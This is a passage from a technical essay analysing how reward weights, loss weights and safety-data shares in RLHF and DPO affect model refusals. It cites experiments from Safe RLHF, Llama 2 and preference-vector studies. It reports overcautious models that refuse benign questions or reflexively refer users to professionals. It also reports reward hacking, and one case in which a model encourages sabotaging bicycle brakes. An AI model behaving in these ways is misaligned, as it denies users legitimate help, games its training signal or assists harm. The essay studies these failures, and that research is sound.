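Because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, Wang and colleagues call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. If the reference has score $r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of that preference, and the reward becomes

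$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The log-sigmoid-centred transformation centres the scores for each prompt. Otherwise, an arbitrary constant in those scores would determine where a response fell on the log-sigmoid curve.

The transformed reward rises almost in a straight line below the reference and flattens above it. A response four points below the reference receives −4.02, a response equal to the reference receives −0.69, and a response four points above it receives −0.02. The first four-point improvement therefore raises the transformed reward by 3.3, and the second raises it by only 0.7. In the earlier example with preference rates of 99% and 99.9%, the transformation lowers the better reply's advantage from a factor of ten to about 1.01.

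### Addition as "good on both"

With two rewards, Wang and colleagues define the goal as a response that is good on both counts. The reward should then be the logarithm of $P(G_H=1 \text{ and } G_S=1 \mid x,y)$, where $G_H$ and $G_S$ mark whether the response is good for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The two reward models supply only the separate probabilities, which many different joint probabilities would fit. Wang and colleagues add the assumption that, for a given prompt and response, the two judgements are independent. The joint probability is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

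$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(H(x,y)-H_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big) + \log\sigma\big(S(x,y)-S_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Their example compares two responses. The balanced one has a 0.9 probability of being good on each count, and the lopsided one has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. A raw Bradley-Terry score, measured from the reference, is the logarithm of the odds, so adding raw scores multiplies odds. The odds are 9 and 9 for the balanced response and about 0.82 and 99 for the lopsided one, and both pairs multiply to 81. The two responses therefore get the same total, although the lopsided one will probably fail on one count. Adding the transformed scores multiplies probabilities instead, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and about 0.45 for the lopsided one. With a KL coefficient of 1, and if both responses were equally likely before training, the trained policy would produce the balanced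 response about 1.8 times as often.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats ties, where different combinations of scores have the same total, as a source of reward hacking. With such ties, training can drift towards whichever reward is easiest to raise, even if each reward is meaningful.

Two invented cases illustrate how the difference affects refusals. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities that a response is good on helpfulness and on harmlessness, in that order. The odds again assume a KL coefficient of 1 and equal starting probabilities.

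| Replies compared | Raw addition favours | Transformed sum favours |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (0.9, 0.9) or lopsided (0.45, 0.99) | neither | balanced, 1.8 to 1 |
| Benign prompt: careful answer (0.7, 0.7) or refusal (0.02, 0.999) | refusal, 3.7 to 1 | answer, 25 to 1 |
| Harmful prompt: full answer (0.95, 0.01) or refusal (0.02, 0.999) | refusal, 106 to 1 | refusal, 2.1 to 1 |

On the benign prompt, the refusal's very high harmlessness score can no longer make up for its uselessness. The same change weakens refusal on the harmful prompt, because the refusal is almost as certain to fail the helpfulness test as the full answer is to fail the harmlessness test. A smaller KL coefficient would widen the gap between the two, to about 1,700 to 1 at 0.1. Using a refusal as the helpfulness reference for the harmful prompt would also widen it, because another refusal would then count as "good" about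 half the time. Some developers multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, which has a similar effect because a score near zero on either one makes the product small.

### When one refusal fails both tests

The independence assumption applies to a single prompt and response, where the remaining variation comes from the people judging. If it holds, knowing that an annotator found the reply unhelpful tells us nothing about whether the same annotator found it harmful. Harmless replies can still be less helpful on the whole, so a correlation between two reward models across many responses does not refute the assumption.

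Suppose someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and it replies only that it cannot discuss the subject. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes refusing to give harmful assistance from refusing to engage with a person who is seeking help, and notes that mentions of self-harm typically express distress. An annotator who reads the message as a plea for help will probably mark the refusal as both unhelpful and harmful. Another, who reads it as a request for a method, may approve of the refusal on both counts. Each annotator's helpfulness and harmlessness marks depend on the same reading of the message, so they are not independent.

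Suppose half of the annotators take each view. Those who see a request for a method approve of the refusal with probability 0.9 on each count, independently, and those who see a plea for help do so with probability 0.1. Each reward model, if accurate, gives a probability of 0.5, and the product is 0.25. The true share who approve on both counts is $0.5\times0.81+0.5\times0.01=0.41$. If every annotator approves of another reply with probability 0.55 on each count, independently, its joint probability is about 0.30. The transformed sum penalises the refusal twice for one disagreement, so it ranks the other reply higher even though more people would find the refusal good on both counts.

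The product can also be too high. If half of the annotators find a reply helpful but harmful and the other half find it harmless but useless, nobody finds it both helpful and harmless, yet the product is still 0.25. The joint probability cannot exceed the smaller of the two separate probabilities or fall below their sum minus one. In Wang and colleagues' example, it must therefore be between 0.80 and 0.90 for the balanced response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the lopsided one, so their conclusion about that pair holds under any kind of dependence. The independence assumption matters most for responses that divide people, as borderline refusals often do.

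Annotators disagree about refusals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied MultiPref, a set of 10,000 response pairs with four annotators each, and found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs. They classified the causes in a sample of these pairs, and a choice between two different refusals was a cause in 20%. The annotators gave overall preferences, so the results do not show how often judgements of harm and helpfulness vary together. But they cast doubt on treating a reward model's output as the share of people who would approve. Even when most annotators had called a pair a tie, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response an average 66% chance of winning. The model was about as decisive on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where they agreed.

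Combining judgements from different people causes a related problem. Pan and colleagues used a rater's own scores on separate criteria to predict which response that rater preferred overall, naming a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The prediction contradicted the rater in 0.6% of comparisons. When they replaced the rater's scores with the average of other raters' scores, the figure rose to 28.8%. Using a single other rater produced about the same increase, so averaging was not the cause. Wang and colleagues made a similar substitution by using Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Those comparisons cannot show whether one person's two judgements of the same response are independent. Rankings of the same pairs on both criteria, like those Dai and colleagues collected, could provide a direct test.

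### The experiment with transformed rewards

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, as reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They used the Anthropic comparisons, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, with half for training the reward models and half reserved for the alignment step. The policy was a very small version of Google's PaLM 2. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred helpfulness responses, then trained it with PPO for 20,000 steps at several KL strengths. The runs that combined the two rewards used only helpfulness prompts.

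They also tried best-of-$k$ sampling, with $k$ up to 191. This method draws $k$ responses from the starting model and returns the one with the highest combined reward. It involves no further training, so it tests the formula for combining rewards without the complications of reinforcement learning.

The baseline was the raw sum $aH+(1-a)S$, with $a$ swept from 0.1 to 0.9. It did best at $a=0.5$ for best-of-$k$ and $a=0.6$ for reinforcement learning. Written as $H+wS$, these are harmlessness weights of 1 and about 0.67. A response counted as a win if a larger T5 model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often in both settings, and its lead in reinforcement learning grew much larger as the policies moved far from the starting model. It also led where there is little opportunity for reward hacking, in best-of-$k$ and close to the starting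 model, so the "good on both" goal probably accounts for some of the gain.

This measure of success matches the goal behind the formula, so the result shows that the transformation achieves that goal better than a tuned raw sum does. It gives no independent reason to prefer that goal. The larger T5 model also learned from the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share their mistakes. Wang and colleagues report no refusal rates for the combined runs, and because they trained only on helpfulness prompts, the effect on harmful requests is uncertain.

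Their harmlessness-only runs are more relevant to refusal. Policies trained on the raw harmlessness reward increasingly told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, whatever the question. The transformation substantially reduced the share of such answers. The count was rough because it included any response containing one of seven words, such as "therapist" or "police". Some of the advice may also have been appropriate.

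### Reference values in place of weights

The transformed sum has no explicit weights. Wang and colleagues argue that weighting it would have no clear interpretation and that the reference values play a similar role. The slope of the curve acts as a weight because it determines how much an extra point of reward adds to the total. For helpfulness, the slope is $1-p_H$, where $p_H$ is the current probability that the response is good for helpfulness, and the same formula applies to harmlessness. For the balanced response in their example, both slopes are 0.1, so the two rewards count equally. For the lopsided response, the slopes are 0.55 and 0.01, so if helpfulness is its weak side, a point of helpfulness counts 55 times as much as a point of harmlessness.

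Raising a reward's reference lowers the probability that a response is good by that reward, which gives the reward more influence. Wang and colleagues set both references at the starting model's median for best-of-$k$, where equal raw weights had worked best. They raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning, where the best raw weight favoured helpfulness. They therefore relied partly on the weight sweep to choose the references, which they say further tuning might improve.

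Moving the references cannot always replace weighting the terms. When a response is far below both references, both slopes are close to 1, and moving either reference barely changes them. A developer who wants a point of severe harm to count ten times as much as a point of lost helpfulness must still multiply the harmlessness term by ten. The sum then no longer represents the probability that the response is good on both counts.

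The choice of reference for each prompt also matters. With harmlessness as the only reward, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference, so similar refusals passed about half the time. With helpfulness alone, they used the estimated 85th percentile of rewards for responses to that prompt. In a further test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as theory predicts, because the reference is the same for every response to a prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward.

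A later comparison by other researchers was less favourable to the log-sigmoid. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a single general reward. The log-sigmoid version with an 85th-percentile reference did not prevent reward hacking. After one pass through the data, the model trained with it had a length-adjusted win rate of 48% against the starting model, compared with 0.1% for the raw reward and 71% for a plain sigmoid of the centred score. Unlike the log-sigmoid, the plain sigmoid has a lower limit as well as an upper one.

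Fu and colleagues did not combine two rewards, and adding plain sigmoids would change the goal. The sum $\sigma(H-H_{\mathrm{ref}})+\sigma(S-S_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the expected number of tests that a response passes, whether or not the two judgements are independent. This is an advantage for divisive refusals. However, a response certain to pass one test and fail the other scores the same as one with an even chance of passing each.

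### A utility curve with a threshold

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, reach a similar shape by way of economics. The Inada conditions describe a utility function for a good such as bread: more is always better, each extra piece adds less, and the first pieces matter enormously to someone who has none. Their transformation of a reward $r$ is

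$$\mathrm{IRT}(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r>\tau\\[2ex] b\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ marks a satisfactory score, $b$ sets the penalty below it, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly further gains lose value. At $\gamma=1$ the upper line becomes $\ln(r-\tau+1)$. The penalty below the threshold has a constant slope, so the function loosely follows the Inada conditions but does not meet the one about scarcity. It also can't be interpreted as a probability, so it doesn't require assuming that judgements are independent.

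The experiment used Gemma 2B for the policy and both reward models, which were trained on the Anthropic data, with helpfulness prompts for reinforcement learning. Only the harmlessness reward was transformed, and the raw helpfulness reward was then added to it. A search over 24 settings selected $b=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\tau=0$. A larger Gemma model judged the resulting policy's responses against those of a policy trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. It called 55% of the harmlessness comparisons ties, and the transformed version won 75% of the rest. It called 19% of the helpfulness comparisons ties, and the transformed version won 52% of the rest. The plain-sum policy had also picked up odd habits, such as adding that it was not a doctor to a reply about hot dog toppings.

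Some of the other runs give reason for caution about these figures. With $\gamma=0$ and $b=1$, the formula reduces to $r-\tau$. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so these runs should perform as well as the plain sum. At thresholds of −10, −1 and 5, however, they had harmlessness win rates of 66%, 47% and 67% against the plain sum, and helpfulness win rates of 51%, 67% and 53%. The shift may have affected how well the algorithm estimated expected rewards during training. The selected setting's 75% for harmlessness is above the range of these runs, but its 52% for helpfulness is near the bottom, so the claim that harmlessness improved without reducing helpfulness is less well supported than it appears.

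Changing $b$ from 2 to 1 had a much larger effect. The policy began "punting", or avoiding the question, and its helpfulness win rate fell to 7%. The formula doesn't readily explain this, because at $b=1$ the transformed harmlessness reward is never steeper than the raw one and so should give the policy no extra incentive to avoid answering. Changing $\gamma$ to 0 instead, which removes the diminishing returns, lowered the harmlessness win rate to 65% and raised the helpfulness win rate to 60%. On the validation data used to choose the setting, the average of the two win rates was only about one percentage point lower with $\gamma=0$ than with the chosen setting.

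The designer still has to decide which rewards to transform and choose three numbers for each. Transforming only harmlessness treats the two kinds of imbalance differently. Suppose the scores in Wang and colleagues' example are measured from the threshold, and the lopsided response is helpful but risky, scoring 0.99 for helpfulness and 0.45 for harmlessness. With a KL coefficient of 1, the selected settings then favour it over the balanced response by about 2.3 to 1. Raising the penalty $b$ above about 6.2 would reverse that preference. The fixed threshold is also hard to interpret because Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable between prompts. A harmlessness score of zero may mean a safe reply to one question and a dangerous reply to another.

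## Experiments that vary weights and data shares

In theory, refusals should barely change over some ranges of reward weight and change abruptly over others. Researchers could test this by training the same starting model at several weights and counting refusals each time. They have run weight sweeps, but have usually recorded win rates or reward scores rather than refusals. The more informative refusal figures come from experiments that changed the training method or the amount of safety data, so they don't isolate the effect of the weight.

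### Seven fixed weights and an adaptive one

Dai and colleagues ran the best-known sweep in their 2023 work on Safe RLHF. They started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. It gave harmful and harmless answers about equally often. They separately trained two more 7B models, a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm. In the first round, the reward model matched the crowdworkers' helpfulness rankings on 78% of held-out comparisons, and the cost model matched their harm rankings on 74%.

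The fixed-weight runs maximised $R-\nu C$ with the weight $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced gains, but Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight during training, did better than either.

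This pattern shows that the weight matters, but it is weak evidence of how the weight affects refusals, because the sweep measured win rates as judged by GPT-4, not over-refusal. A model trained at $\nu=100$ might have refused nearly every request or given vague, safe answers, and either could produce a high harmlessness win rate and a low helpfulness one. The evaluation prompts came from 14 harm categories, public datasets and red-teaming, without a separate set of benign prompts that merely look dangerous.

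The highest weights also weakened the KL penalty relative to the reward. If the fixed-weight runs used the same KL coefficient as the main experiment, 0.1, then dividing the objective by 100 shows that $\nu=100$ is equivalent to a weight of 1 on the cost, 0.01 on helpfulness and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The policy could therefore move much further from Alpaca-7B than at $\nu=1$. Some of the helpfulness lost at the highest weights may have come from the weaker KL penalty rather than from the balance between the two rewards.

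Safe RLHF replaces $\nu$ with the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. The update is

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is a moving average of the cost minus the limit, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. In the first round, $\lambda$ started at 1, $\alpha$ was 0.01 and the limit was 0. With an average cost of 2, one update would raise $\lambda$ by about 2%. With an average cost of −3, it would lower $\lambda$ by about 3%.

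Because $\lambda_k$ also appears on the right-hand side, a small multiplier grows slowly. If the average cost stayed at 2, $\lambda$ would take about 25 updates to double from 1 but about 250 to double from 0.1. A policy that has been safe for a long time could therefore become harmful again for a while before the multiplier rose much. Dai and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 0.04 in the second and third rounds, which would make these adjustments four times as fast.

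The multiplier depends on the safety labels, which gave the cost a meaningful zero, but the harm rankings mattered too. The method improved harmlessness much less when the cost was only a safety classifier's output. Such a classifier learns to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, so it may give little guidance about which of two unsafe responses is worse.

### Why the adaptive run did better

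Dai and colleagues concluded that fixed weights, even moderate ones, could not resolve the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Their result is weaker evidence for this than it appears. In theory, for any limit on average harm, some fixed weight can reach the same compromise as an ideal policy under that limit. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore have come from a better weight that the sweep missed, the order in which training emphasised the two rewards, or some other difference between the runs.

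One such difference is in the KL penalty. Safe RLHF adds half of the penalty to the reward and half to the cost, then divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$. In the notation of the fixed-weight runs, the result is

$$\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}
=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\left[R-\lambda C-\frac{\beta(1+\lambda)}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right]$$

At $\lambda=1$, the bracketed expression equals the fixed-weight objective with $\nu=1$. At $\lambda=9$, its KL coefficient is five times as large. The adaptive method therefore restrains the policy more strongly when it puts more weight on harm, whereas a fixed-weight run keeps the same coefficient at every $\nu$. Both kinds of training may also have included a loss that rewards the model for reproducing the Alpaca example answers, which the simple KL formula omits. A fixed-weight run at the multiplier's final value, with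 a matching KL penalty, would show whether changing the weight during training helped.

The full procedure also included two more rounds of data collection and training. By the end, crowdworkers labelled 2.45% of the model's responses on the evaluation set harmful, compared with 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo score was 364 points above Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons between the two. GPT-4 scored 245 and 268 points above Alpaca-7B. The gain in helpfulness makes it unlikely that the final model had simply learned to refuse everything. But each round also added new preference data, reward models and prompts, so the improvements cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone.

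### Agreement on one label and on two

Dai and colleagues also tested whether people are more consistent when they judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They had workers label the first-round responses again, this time with one overall preference per pair. Agreement between workers was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, but 61.65% for the overall preference. When researchers checked a 10% sample, their average agreement with the workers was at least 90% for the separate labels and below 80% for the single label.

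These differences support separate measurement, but only modestly. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. The separate labels achieved 38% of the possible improvement over that rate for helpfulness and 33% for safety, while the single label achieved 23%. Workers therefore still disagreed often about each quality. A preliminary consultation had found that workers could have trouble understanding the artificial separation between helpfulness and safety, so the researchers wrote two guides to help. The agreement figures come from about 70 selected workers who followed detailed instructions and may have been more consistent than untrained raters.

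Higher agreement also does not establish independence. A halo effect shared by all the workers, such as a dislike of rude replies, would raise their agreement on harmlessness. To detect it, a researcher would need to vary tone while holding harm constant.

A policy trained with PPO on single overall preference labels became notably more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its harmlessness improved much less than Safe RLHF's. One explanation is that workers let helpfulness dominate when they chose an overall winner. The comparison cannot test this explanation separately, because the single-label policy also lacked a separate cost model and a multiplier.

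### Weights on losses

Direct methods such as DPO have no reward scores to multiply, so the weight goes on the loss for each set of labels. In 2026, Chen and colleagues varied this weight on newer and smaller models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. They tested helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, with the helpfulness and harmlessness weights summing to 1. They trained on data from the same Safe RLHF collection.

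A weight on the loss has a different effect from a weight on the reward. Suppose a prompt has one answer and one refusal, the helpfulness label favours the answer, and the harmlessness label favours the refusal. Let $w$ now be the share of the loss weight on harmlessness, and let $d$ be $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of refusing since the start of training. The weighted DPO loss for the pair is

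$$-w\log\sigma(d)-(1-w)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(d)=w$, so training multiplies the starting odds of refusing by $\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}$. If the model initially refuses 10% of the time and $\beta=0.5$, the refusal rate falls to 0.7% at $w=0.2$, stays at 10% at $w=0.5$ and rises to 64% at $w=0.8$. With $\beta=0.1$, the rate at $w=0.8$ would be above 99.99%.

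Equal loss weights therefore leave the starting model's preference between the two responses in this conflict unchanged. Equal reward weights usually shift it toward the response favoured by the larger score gap. The loss also depends only on which response each label favours, so it treats a slightly risky answer and a very dangerous one the same if they have the same pair of labels. In practice, a model trains on many related pairs with inconsistent labels, and those inconsistencies can carry some information about how strong a preference is.

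Chen and colleagues compared three methods at each weight: the plain weighted loss, a variant called AMoPO that adapts the weighting during training, and their own method, which adjusts each training step when the two objectives conflict. They scored responses with a reward model and a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. Their method generally gave the best trade-off between the two scores. At high harmlessness weights, it scored slightly lower on harmlessness than the other methods but substantially higher on helpfulness. They also had GPT-5.1 judge the responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. Their method's win rates against the other two ranged from 47% to 71% at equal weights, and from 53% to 77% at a helpfulness weight of 0.8.

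The experiment did not keep the trained models at the same distance from the starting model. Training mostly used a standard software library's default DPO settings, so that distance could vary with the weight. The results include reward scores and win rates but not refusal rates, though published examples show how replies changed.

In one example, a user asks the instruction-tuned Qwen model for a sexually explicit scene between two adults. The model trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 apologises and declines in a single sentence. The model trained with a weight of 0.5 also declines, but offers to write a romantic scene focused on character development and atmosphere. Röttger and colleagues would count both replies as full refusals, so in this case the lower weight made the refusal more useful without changing the refusal rate.

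Another user has accidentally kicked a classmate and pretended that nothing happened. Both models suggest apologising and listening to the classmate's reaction. The reply at 0.8 is more reassuring, while the one at 0.5 is warmer but also says that kicking someone is never right. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that a higher harmlessness weight does not reduce helpfulness on ordinary requests. The evidence is weak because it comes from one request that there was little reason to refuse, and that request doesn't resemble the prompts that usually provoke over-refusal.

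Replies can also differ greatly between methods at the same weight. The three methods were each used to train a version of the Gemma base model with only 0.2 of the weight on harmlessness, and each version received a message from someone planning to break another person's bicycle brakes. AMoPO's version called it a great plan and suggested quietly making the brakes less effective. The version trained with the plain weighted loss warned about getting into trouble, but also oddly suggested that the other person might not know how to maintain a bicycle. The version trained with adjusted steps told the user not to do it.

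### A fixed distance from the starting model

Takakura and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of unequal movement by setting the same target KL divergence, 0.1, for every weight. They trained Alpaca-7B on $w_1H+(1-w_1)S$ with separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models based on Qwen3 4B. After each update, a controller raised $\beta$ by up to 2% if the policy's KL divergence was above the target and lowered $\beta$ by up to 2% if it was below. They repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B.

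This design makes the weights easier to compare. If $\beta$ stays fixed, changing the weight can alter both the direction the policy moves and how far it moves. With a fixed KL target, each policy moves about the same distance, so the weight mainly affects the direction. Doubling both rewards should then have no lasting effect, because the controller would eventually double $\beta$ too.

The KL target may also limit how much refusal can change. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies and the starting model refuses it 10% of the time. A KL divergence of 0.1, measured over whole responses as in the paper's definition, allows the refusal rate to rise only to about 26%. Since the target applies to the average over prompts, the policy could instead refuse about 4% of prompts every time and leave the rest unchanged, because moving one prompt from 10% to 100% refusal adds about 2.3 units of KL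 divergence. If the training software averaged the divergence over tokens, the limit would be much looser for long replies. A sweep under a tight target might therefore show little change in the overall refusal rate even when the weight strongly influenced which prompts changed.

The researchers mainly wanted to know how the policies performed when users drew several responses and kept the best. Reward models based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored replies to 1,000 validation prompts. When each policy gave one reply, ordinary training on the weighted sum did at least as well as the researchers' method, which trains a policy specifically for repeated sampling. When each policy gave four replies and the evaluation kept the best one for the reward in question, their method gave the better trade-off at the same target distance. The pattern was similar with eight replies and with Mistral.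 These scores show that a weight's effect depends on how people sample from the model, but they don't measure how often the model refuses.

### Refusals of harmless questions

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, did count refusals on benign prompts. Their method sets the balance after training. They fine-tuned one model to prefer helpful responses and another, using the same pairs with the labels reversed, to prefer unhelpful ones. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gave a helpfulness vector, and the same procedure gave a harmlessness vector. The final model is

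$$\theta=\theta_{\mathrm{base}}+\eta_H\,\phi_H+\eta_S\,\phi_S$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{base}}$ contains the starting model's parameters, $\phi_H$ and $\phi_S$ are the two vectors, and the coefficients $\eta_H$ and $\eta_S$ control their strength. Changing the balance takes seconds because it requires no further training. The coefficients scale changes to parameters, however, so doubling one need not have the same effect as doubling a reward weight.

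The refusal test used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions, where declining to answer is rarely necessary. Liang and colleagues compared their method, with both coefficients set to 1, with four others. Reward Soup trains separate helpfulness and harmlessness policies by reinforcement learning and averages their parameters. "Safety-first DPO" uses the helpfulness label only if both responses are safe and otherwise uses the harmlessness label. BFPO builds a combined ranking of the two qualities into a DPO-style loss. GPT-4o scored helpfulness and harmlessness on separate sets of prompts. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

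| Method | Refusals of benign questions | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 21.2% | 8.44 | 5.94 |
| Reward Soup | 18.9% | 8.60 | 5.81 |
| Preference vectors | 10.1% | 8.04 | 6.09 |
| Safety-first DPO | 6.7% | 6.53 | 5.60 |
| BFPO | 6.5% | 5.94 | 5.42 |

Preference vectors scored much higher on harmlessness than the two methods that refused least, and refused three to four percentage points more often. Reward Soup refused nearly twice as often as preference vectors, for a much smaller further gain in harmlessness. This resembles the diminishing return that theory predicts at high harmlessness weights, but these are different training methods, so the comparison does not show the effect of changing a single weight.

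Liang and colleagues suggest that Safe RLHF and Reward Soup have higher refusal rates because of reward hacking, in which reinforcement learning over-optimised the harmlessness reward and made the models too cautious. The refusal rates fit this explanation, but they would also fit a greater effective weight on harmlessness or a weaker KL penalty. A reward model that accurately reflected overcautious annotators could also cause them without any hacking. Distinguishing these explanations would require examining the harmlessness reward on the benign questions and checking whether people judged the refusals to be safer.

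A second comparison kept the vector method but replaced DPO with PPO as the way of training the models from which the vectors came. It produced a striking increase in refusals. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores in this table come from the Safe RLHF reward and cost models:

| Model | Benign refusals, DPO and PPO | Helpfulness, DPO and PPO | Harmlessness, DPO and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.4% and 70.7% | 1.39 and 1.89 | 3.59 and 5.48 |
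| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% and 69.8% | 2.00 and 2.47 | 3.25 and 5.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3% and 82.5% | 1.34 and 0.32 | 2.47 and 3.11 |

For both Llama models, the PPO version earned a higher average helpfulness score even though it refused about 70% of the harmless factual questions. The prompts for that score came from TruthfulQA, Safe RLHF data and a general instruction dataset. Better answers to the other prompts may have outweighed the refusals, or the reward model may have rated the refusals too generously. Someone who looked only at the two average rewards would have missed the refusals and concluded that PPO improved both helpfulness and harmlessness.

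Refusals also varied with the starting model. In the same table, with DPO, the same data and both coefficients at 1, they ranged from 10.1% for one model to 26.3% for another. PPO may also have changed the parameters more than DPO did, which would make a coefficient of 1 a stronger intervention under PPO. The comparison of PPO and DPO shows that the training algorithm can have a very large effect on refusals, but not what balance each algorithm would reach after careful tuning.

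Liang and colleagues also varied both coefficients on Llama 3.1 8B, using every combination of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores changed smoothly in the intended directions, and the two qualities interfered with each other relatively little. This is some of the better evidence that a developer can control them separately. They did not report refusals of benign requests for these combinations, so refusals might still have changed abruptly, as they did between DPO and PPO.

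Although the vectors were trained separately, adding vectors for other qualities changed the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. On Llama 3.2 3B, adding a vector for supportive psychological counselling lowered helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.04 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.91. Adding an honesty vector instead raised helpfulness to 2.27 and lowered harmlessness slightly, to 3.37.

### More safety data

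Some developers have varied the amount of safety training data while leaving the rewards unchanged. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) describes an experiment that measured how this affects false refusals. The researchers used the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples each time and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As they added more safety data, safety scores improved considerably while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

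The false refusal rate rose on both test sets. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, it rose from about 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 borderline prompts, which were safe but written to sound unsafe, it rose from 15% to 27%. One of these asked for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of sweet. The average helpfulness score barely reflected the increase in false refusals because ordinary prompts rarely lead to refusals. The 12-point increase on borderline prompts is about three times its standard error, so prompt sampling alone is unlikely to explain it.

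*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports on mixtures of safety and helpfulness data that included adversarial and borderline prompts. The 8B model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70B model to reach comparable safety. The larger model was also better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones, which gave it a better balance between unsafe answers and false refusals. A mixture that suits one model may therefore make another too cautious or too permissive.

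*Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) similarly found that adding more safety data indiscriminately tended to make models "overly safe", so that they refused more often without better understanding what a safe response required. The researchers grouped the safety data by type of risk and found that the effect of adding more data differed between groups. They then achieved better safety with less data by choosing the examples more carefully.

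These results make it hard to treat the share of safety data as a single setting. A safety dataset can include both harmful prompts paired with preferred refusals, which teach the model to decline, and borderline prompts paired with preferred answers, which teach it to help. Adding equal amounts of the two could help the model distinguish harmful requests from benign ones without changing its overall refusal rate much.

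### Why a data share is not a reward weight

The difference is clearest in reinforcement learning. Let $q(x)$ be the share of training prompts that are prompt $x$, and let $J_x$ be the weighted reward minus the KL penalty for that prompt. Training maximises

$$\sum_x q(x)\,J_x\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

If training could adjust the replies to each prompt independently, it would maximise each $J_x$ separately. Any share $q(x)$ above zero would then give the same best reply to $x$. Raising the proportion of harmful prompts from 10% to 50% would therefore leave every optimal refusal rate unchanged, but raising the harmlessness weight could change all of them.

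The proportion of each type of prompt matters in practice because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts and training stops before reaching the optimum. This is why Anthropic's researchers could make their early models less evasive by changing the prompt mix. The size of the effect depends on how similarly the model represents the prompts internally and how many updates it receives.

A data share can resemble a loss weight in direct preference training. If the same pair appeared many times and a fraction $s$ of its labels favoured refusal, DPO would reach the same balance as with a harmlessness loss weight of $s$. But real safety data rarely consists of repeated copies. New examples introduce new topics, refusals and mistakes, so doubling the data provides information that doubling the weight on existing data cannot.

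If a developer uses the data to train a reward model, a larger share of safety comparisons may also change how that model scores refusals and answers. The gap between their harmlessness scores would then change even if $w$ stayed the same. The policy's refusals could rise if the reward model learned to give too much weight to alarming words, or fall if it learned to recognise harmless uses of them.

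The Llama 2 experiment held the amount of helpfulness data fixed, so the versions with more safety data also had more data in total. An increase in refusals could therefore come partly from longer training. Bai and colleagues instead fixed the total amount of data for their reward models, so more harmlessness data meant less helpfulness data. With this design, an increase in refusals could come partly from forgetting or never learning how to help. Using both designs on the same model would help separate these effects.

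### Judges, seeds and model size

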